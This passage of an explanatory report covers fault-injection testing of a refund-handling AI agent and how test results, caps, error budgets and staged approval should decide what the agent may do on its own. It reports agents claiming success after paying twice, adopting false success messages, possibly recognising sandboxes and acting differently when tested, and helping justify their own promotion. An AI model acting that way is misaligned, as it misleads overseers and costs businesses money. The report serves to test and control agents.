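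The software that serves the model is also part of the environment. On ToolMaze tasks with no fault, Llama-3.3-70B passed 82% of runs on software built by Woo and colleagues but only 24% on llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. This 58-point gap is far larger than most of the recovery effects they measured.

The shop can reduce this uncertainty by testing how the provider's service behaves before testing the agent. If the provider offers a test account, a short script can use it to measure how soon a refund appears in the list, repeat a request with the same key, try that key with a different amount, and save the error messages. The tester then builds these results into the simulation and reruns the script whenever the provider changes the service. A test account may be simpler than the live service, so the shop should also compare the agent's first supervised refunds with the sandbox results.

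### Combined faults get little testing

Most experiments, including Li's, inject one fault at a time. In Xu's planned recovery tests, 188 trials contained 200 restarts, so only a few trials had more than one.

An agent that passes a separate test for each of two faults may still fail when both occur together. Suppose the agent sends the 120-dollar refund, gets a timeout and waits, as it should. While the request is in flight, the customer phones and a colleague refunds the same item. The agent then finds a 120-dollar refund on the list, assumes it is its own and closes the ticket. When the original request goes through, the customer has received 240 dollars. The agent's check would have been right if the late refund had been the only fault, and rereading the order before paying would have stopped the agent if the only fault had been the colleague's refund. To handle both, the agent has to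 recognise its own refund by a reference number instead of the amount.

Woo and colleagues provide some evidence that repeated failures change behaviour, so a test with one failure can be a poor guide to what a model does after several. Llama-3.1-8B almost never stopped after one unfixable error, but it stopped in 41 of 60 cases when the history contained two of its failed calls and in 58 of 60 when it contained three.

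Five classes of fault form ten pairs, and the order and timing within each pair also matter, so few teams can test every combination. Pairs that affect the same check are a sensible place to start. For the refund, these include a timeout combined with a colleague's change, a timeout combined with a crash during recovery, and a refund limit lowered while the first request is in flight.

### The agent may recognise the test

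A model that detects it is in a sandbox may act more carefully than it would in real use, or less carefully because no real money is at stake. There is little direct evidence on how often either happens in fault-injection tests of tool-using agents. Li's check for leaks covered only whether agents could tell that a write had taken effect, so the agents may still have detected that all the services were simulated.

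The test set-up can give the model clues that it is being tested. Iannillo and colleagues' proxy adds a header to the replies it alters so that logging software can identify them, but a framework that passed the header on to the model would reveal the fault. Invented company names, round amounts and a tool that moves the clock forward could have a similar effect.

Cues can also change an agent's behaviour without revealing that it is being tested. When *SSCBench* removed a prompt to reread the booking after a change, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and adopted the false success message in all 115, up from 76. A sandbox that is more helpful than the real tool can therefore make an agent look more careful than it would be with that tool.

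The tester can read the complete text sent to the model and remove anything that wouldn't appear in production. A more informative check is to run the same faults in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic records and tool descriptions. If the agent behaves differently, the results from the artificial version don't reliably show how it will behave in production. If it behaves the same, the model could still have recognised both versions as tests, and this may have affected its behaviour.

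### What a test report should state

The right-hand column shows how a shop might fill in a report on one fault. Its numbers are invented.

| Item | Example for the refund |
|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, framework version and settings; automatic retries off; saved copy of the text the model received |
| Service | Simulated; refund list has no lag; tool accepts no keys; requests take effect within 30 seconds; checked against the provider's test account last week |
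| Fault | Service pays 120 dollars and the reply is lost, once per run |
| Tasks | 12 templates with 25 runs each; the agent had completed every template without a fault |
| Faults fired | 288 of 300; in 9 runs the agent never requested the refund, and 3 runs have no receipt |
| Controls | 300 runs with no fault and 300 with the harness idle; no duplicates in either |
| Outcome and scoring | No duplicates in 288 runs, from the effect ledger; 280 refunds completed and 8 handed to a colleague |
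| Evidence the agent saw | It read the refund list before its next action in 285 runs |
| Uncertainty | Upper 95% bound of about 6%, assuming ρ = 0.2 |
| Not tested | Combined faults, requests that land late, and behaviour on the live service |
| Changes after the first results | One template reworded; all of its runs repeated |

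## How should the results decide what an agent may do on its own?

A test report on lost refund replies can support a decision about refunds but not one about deleting customer accounts, even if the same agent would do both. The shop therefore has to split the agent's authority into separate permissions and decide on each one from the tests that cover it.

### Authority for one type of action at a time

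The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes the actions an agent can take from its freedom to decide how to act. It lists scope, reversibility and autonomy among the factors that determine risk. In one arrangement it describes, the agent works on its own and needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.

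The refund agent's permissions might look like this, with illustrative limits.

| Action | Limit on amount | Limit on rate | Can the shop reverse it? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a ticket | None | 100 an hour | Yes | Independent |
| Refund a returned item | 200 dollars | 40 an hour | Partly | Independent within the limits |
| Email a confirmation | One per refund | 40 an hour | No | Independent once the payment service confirms the refund |
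| Delete an account | None set | None set | No | None |

Passing every refund test does not qualify the agent to delete accounts on its own (the last row). Checking a list of refunds is a different skill from recognising which account to delete, and a later payment can correct a refund error but cannot restore a deleted account. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) likewise gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill.

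Good results also shouldn't raise an agent's authority without limit. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that the person who grants authority fixes a ceiling *B*, the set of effects the agent may ever cause under that grant. If the system proposes the authority *P*′ at some moment, the agent gets

*P* = *P*′ ∩ *B*,

which is the part of the proposal that lies under the ceiling. Evidence can widen *P*, but only a new grant can change *B*. The reason is that the agent often produces the evidence itself, through its task outcomes and error rates, so a faulty or manipulated agent could otherwise help to justify its own promotion. The shop might set a ceiling of 200 dollars, start the agent at 50 and raise the limit as results come in.

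Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can make it exceed the ceiling if software outside its control checks every effect and never underestimates what a request will do. The proof doesn't show that actions below the ceiling are right. For example, the check would allow two $80 refunds for the same item.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* warns that a sequence of individually permitted actions can have a result nobody authorised. For example, an agent that may change a customer's bank details and issue refunds can send money to the wrong account in two permitted steps. The shop should test such pairs of permissions together before granting both.

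### A decision in four steps

For each permission, the shop can work through the results in this order:

1. Check the conditions that allow no failure, such as never refunding another customer's order. A single violation blocks the permission.
2. For failures the shop can tolerate now and then, take the upper confidence bound on the rate instead of the observed rate.
3. Use that bound to calculate the expected monthly loss, and compare it with the cost of the alternatives.
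4. Work out the worst single loss, and set limits that keep it to an amount the shop could absorb.

A clean test is not enough for the conditions in step 1. Three hundred independent runs without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of 1%, which would mean 100 refunds to the wrong customer in a month with 10,000 refunds. If the shop can't accept even one, software outside the model has to block it, and the test should check that software.

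Step 4 can overrule step 3, because an average can hide a disaster. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured 15 models on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They leave safety out of the overall average, because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could still score well. Their separate safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation,

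where severity runs from 0.25 for a mild violation to 1 for a severe one. This score is also an average. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a mild violation in 4%. A shop that could survive four small mistakes but not one ruinous one needs to look at the worst case separately.

### The refund agent's expected loss

Suppose the shop pays *N* = 10,000 refunds a month, a share *a* = 0.2% of them end in an ambiguous outcome, and each is worth *c* = 120 dollars. If an ambiguous outcome leads to a duplicate with probability *p*, the expected loss is

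*N* × *a* × *p* × *c*.

There are 20 ambiguous outcomes a month. The table leaves out any money the shop recovers.

| Probability of a duplicate | Duplicates per month | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 11.2 | 1,344 dollars |
| 6% | 1.2 | 144 dollars |
| 1% | 0.2 | 24 dollars |

The 56% is Li's result for frontier models when the write lands late, so the first row applies only if all 20 requests are late. If only one in ten were late and the rest were lost replies, for which Li's figure was 0.5%, the combined probability would be about 6%. The shop therefore needs to know what share of the requests are late writes and what share are lost replies, as well as the total.

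The same test result can also lead to either of the two lower rows. As the previous section showed, 300 runs without a duplicate put an upper bound on the duplicate rate of about 6% if the runs reuse 12 templates, and about 1% if they are independent. The agent is the same in both cases, but the shop knows less about it when the runs reuse templates.

Alternatively, the agent could send refunds but hand every ambiguous one to an employee. At 2 dollars of staff time per case, this costs 40 dollars a month. Letting the agent recover on its own is cheaper only if *p* is below 2/120, or about 1.7%. With a bound of 6%, the shop should hand the cases over. With a bound of 1%, it could leave them to the agent and save 16 dollars a month, but that would hardly pay for writing dozens of new test templates. A company with a thousand times as many refunds would save 16,000 dollars a month, so the larger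 test would be worthwhile.

### What a cap does to the worst case

Suppose refunds average 120 dollars and the largest is 5,000 dollars. Paying the largest one twice would cost almost three years' worth of expected losses at the 6% rate. If the agent may refund at most 200 dollars on its own, a single duplicate can cost at most 200 dollars.

If 5% of refunds exceed the cap, colleagues have to approve 500 a month, which costs 1,000 dollars in staff time. That is more than the whole expected loss at 6%, so the cap makes sense only as protection against a rare large loss.

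A cap on refund amount also doesn't limit how many refunds can go wrong at once. Suppose the payment service is slow for ten hours overnight. Every refund times out but still goes through later, and the agent resends each one once.

| Limits in force | Largest possible loss that night |
|---|---|
| 40 refunds an hour | 400 duplicates of up to 5,000 dollars, or 2 million dollars |
| 40 an hour, at most 200 dollars each | 80,000 dollars |
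| The same, and the agent stops after five unresolved refunds in a day | 1,000 dollars |

The stop rule should rarely interrupt normal work. With 20 ambiguous outcomes a month, five would fall on the same day by chance about once in four years. But the rule can't detect a request that the transport delivers twice, because the agent sees no error. The possible loss from that fault depends on how often the shop compares its records with the payment provider's statement. Double payments would cost about 40,000 dollars if they went undetected for a day, and about 1,700 dollars if they went undetected for an hour.

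The cap should also apply to the total refunded on each order, or two payments of 120 dollars would both pass it.

### When the tool is the problem

If an agent fails the late-refund test, giving every write an idempotency key may help more than switching to a better model. In Li's experiments, the best model without the keys made duplicates in 25% of these cases, which would cost the shop 600 dollars a month. Adding the keys reduced the rate across four models to 9%, or 216 dollars a month.

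The team can find what to fix by replacing the agent with a script that follows the best routine the tool contract allows. If the script also pays twice or leaves customers unpaid, the contract is inadequate and a new model won't help. If the script passes and the agent fails, the cause is in the model, the prompt or the framework.

The most useful repairs would make the refund tool accept a key, guarantee that a request expires after a stated time, or let the agent look up a refund by its own reference number. If the provider won't offer any of these, the shop can split the permission further by letting the agent send a refund for the first time but not resend one whose outcome is unknown.

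### From the sandbox to independent refunds

The agent can gain authority in stages. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Pays simulated refunds | No forbidden failure; expected and worst losses within the shop's limits |
| Shadow running | Proposes refunds for real cases, which software records but doesn't send | Staff have explained every difference between 500 proposals and their own decisions |
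| Approved writes | Sends each real refund after a colleague approves it | 1,000 refunds match the provider's statement; reviewers catch planted errors |
| Capped independent writes | Refunds up to 50 dollars, ten an hour | Two months within the loss budget; passes live drills |
| Wider limits | Refunds up to 200 dollars, 40 an hour | Results stay within budget; the team retests after changes |

Shadow running shows whether the agent picks the right refund, but it sends no payments, so it can't show how the agent recovers from a fault such as a missing reply to a payment request. The sandbox tests therefore have to cover recovery before the agent handles real money.

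Weber and Taneja give an explicit rule for promotion: an agent moves up if people correct its work less often than they did three review periods earlier, the correction rate is below a threshold, its work passes a quality score where one exists, and a person authorises the move. Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections in either period, because its rate hasn't fallen. A fixed threshold for the correction rate would be enough. Their pilot measured the quality of written answers on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, so it provides no evidence that the rule promotes the right agents.

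*Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents do, defines five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. It ties each level to a class of task. The highest level requires signed records of where each piece of work came from, a ledger that others can replay, and automatic withdrawal if results get worse.

### What should withdraw authority

An agent should lose authority more easily than it gains it. Weber and Taneja require a person to approve every promotion but let software demote an agent immediately. A demotion can restrict a permission without removing it. The *Five-Plane* architecture lists six responses besides allowing or denying an action: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. After an unexplained duplicate, the shop might narrow the limit from 200 to 50 dollars. After a refund to the wrong customer, the shop should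 remove the permission until it knows the cause.

The shop can borrow the error budget from Google's reliability engineers for failures it can tolerate in small numbers. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes one for an imaginary game service. A target of 99.9% successful requests allows 1,000 errors in a million requests over four weeks. If the service exceeds that number, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and write a report.

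Under that policy, the service keeps running but new releases stop. This makes sense if releases cause most outages, as in Thurgood's example, where they cause about 70%. But an agent can keep making duplicate payments without a new release, so exceeding the error budget should also reduce what the agent may do.

Suppose the shop allows $240 of duplicate refunds a month, or two refunds of $120 each, and reduces the agent's authority when a third occurs. If duplicates occur independently, the budget would work as follows.

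| True probability of a duplicate | Months in which the agent exceeds the budget |
|---|---|
| 56% | 99.9% |
| 6% | 12% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

The budget would catch a very bad agent almost at once, but it would also demote a 6% agent about once every eight months even though nothing had changed. The shop should decide in advance whether to accept that or set a larger budget.

Google doesn't always apply such budgets strictly. In a Google Cloud example, an outage uses 70% of a 30-day budget, and background errors push the total over budget. The engineers may still continue releases if they judge the cause rare or adequately addressed, because the policy deliberately favours fast development. For refunds, that judgement isn't enough on its own. AWS recommends turning each production incident into a permanent test, and the agent should pass that test before it gets its old limit back.

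### Which changes call for a new test

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) separates the question of whether a test report is accurate from whether it still applies. For example, a trading agent may have passed its tests in calm markets. If the market then crashes, the results are still accurate, but the conditions they depended on are gone, so the agent should be allowed to do less on its own even though nobody has changed it.

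Zhang and Zhang list changes that can make an old grant of authority unsafe, including a new model, tool, subagent or set of stored memories. Applied to the refund, the list might become:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | How the agent acts after an error | All fault tests with the live agent |
| Edited prompt, new memory or framework update | The same, including automatic retries | A sample of each fault class, then everything if results differ |
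| New refund tool, error message or key lifetime | The tool contract | The service itself, then all refund tests |
| New refund limit or approval rule | Which refunds need approval | Policy changes before, during and after a refund |
| New subagent | Who can send a refund | Permissions and duplicate requests |
| Slower payment provider | The assumed mix of faults | Late refunds, then the expected loss |

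Until the new tests pass, the agent can go back to needing approval for its writes. The shop shouldn't exempt small prompt edits from testing, because Rabanser and colleagues found that many models' success still depended on how the user worded a request, even when the meaning stayed the same.

AWS recommends requiring failure tests in every release and stopping the release if the agent handles faults worse than before. These tests don't catch changes the team didn't make, such as a provider's unannounced update to its model or payment service. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also recommend repeating tests at regular intervals.

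Lowering an agent's limit, like revoking a permission, must also stop requests already in a queue. Shajari numbers each version of the agent's authority, so the software that carries out trades can reject a queued trade whose number is out of date. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

### Does human approval make testing unnecessary?

A shop could instead have a colleague approve every refund. At 2 dollars each, 10,000 approvals would cost 20,000 dollars a month, about 15 times the expected loss from duplicates even at the 56% rate. That makes approval an expensive and not very effective way to prevent duplicates, though it also catches other mistakes that this comparison leaves out, such as a refund for an item nobody returned.

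Approval settles whether the customer is owed the money, but the transport can still deliver the approved request twice. If the agent asks to retry after a timeout, a colleague without the payment provider's records can't judge any better than the agent whether to allow it. The agent's final report doesn't help either, since Li's agents usually reported success even after a duplicate.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. This argument holds for failures the reviewer can see, such as bad code, but not for a payment whose outcome is missing from the screen.

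Reviewers also become less careful. Weber and Taneja point out that a falling correction rate may mean the agent has improved or people have stopped checking. IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, and Weber and Taneja suggest planting cases with known answers. If the shop plants 20 faulty refund requests and colleagues approve 15, the shop should count on approval to stop only a quarter of such errors.

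Approval is most useful where tests say little, as with very large refunds, unusual cases and actions that nobody can undo.

### What published frameworks require

The AWS guidance in the Agentic AI Lens recommends a failure test suite for every agent, with a named owner for each category of failure and a review every quarter. It sets no minimum pass rate and doesn't connect the results to the agent's permissions.

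Singapore's framework is closer to the staged approach. It recommends testing an agent's accuracy, tool use and policy compliance before deployment, then rolling it out gradually with continuous monitoring. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary of the first version, adds that tests should cover the entire workflow and that the roll-out should begin with certain users or features. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA is also preparing guidelines for testing agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from MDDI, the country's digital ministry.

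The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists documented error rates and recorded tests under difficult conditions among the ways to show that a system meets these requirements. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is a legal analysis meant to inform the standards, guidelines and measurement methods that would fill in the details.

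The original dates for these rules were 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system, according to a document from the Council of the EU. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Rabanser and colleagues come closest to linking test results to an agent's authority. They suggest that organisations require an agent to meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before it leaves the sandbox, and raise those levels as its autonomy increases. They give no figures for these levels.

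Their fault test also wouldn't be enough for a refund agent. They found that most models handled faults well, but the test in their published pseudocode is mild. It selects 20% of calls for a fault and then gives the software three chances to recover, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees a fault in only about 2% of calls. A call that returns a fault also never runs, so the test never includes a payment that goes through but whose reply is lost.

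No organisation seems to have published both its fault-test results and what it let its agents do on their own as a result, though some may have internal rules for this. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, an opinion piece by a software company's technology chief, argues that businesses should be able to show an auditor how their agents behave when something breaks, but it offers no data or thresholds. A company that wants thresholds today has to derive them from its own losses.

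### Does only production experience count?

Some engineers will object that a sandbox proves little and that only an agent's record of handling real refunds should justify giving it more authority. They have a point, because a simulated payment service may be simpler than the real one, the agent may recognise the test, and nobody can inject a fault they haven't thought of.

But real experience with rare faults accumulates slowly. In the example, 1,000 refunds produce about two ambiguous outcomes. Even an agent that pays twice in 56% of them has about a one-in-three chance of completing all 1,000 without a duplicate. Observing 300 ambiguous outcomes would take 15 months and, at the 56% rate, lead the shop to pay about 20,000 dollars in duplicate refunds. By then, the shop will probably have changed the model. An agent may also appear to have made no duplicate payments only because nobody compared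 its record with the provider's statement.

Production drills avoid some of these problems. The shop can place orders with its own payment cards and ask the agent to refund them through the live payment service. A proxy either discards the service's reply after the refund goes through, or reports a timeout and forwards the request 90 seconds later. If the agent pays twice, the money goes back to the shop, which loses only the fees. Sixty independent drills without a duplicate would give an upper bound of about 5% on the duplicate rate. A team could run them in a few days instead of waiting three months for 60 natural cases.

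The drills should never touch a real customer's order, and someone must be able to stop them immediately. AWS describes a similar choice for pre-release tests between a shared staging environment, which reveals problems sooner, and a separate one, which limits the damage.

A drill can also test how fast the shop can withdraw the agent's authority. If staff need 30 minutes to block an agent that is allowed to send 40 refunds an hour of up to 200 dollars each, it can refund as much as 4,000 dollars after they decide to stop it.

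The shop still has to get the other numbers in the expected loss from real refunds: how many it pays, how large they are and how many end ambiguously.
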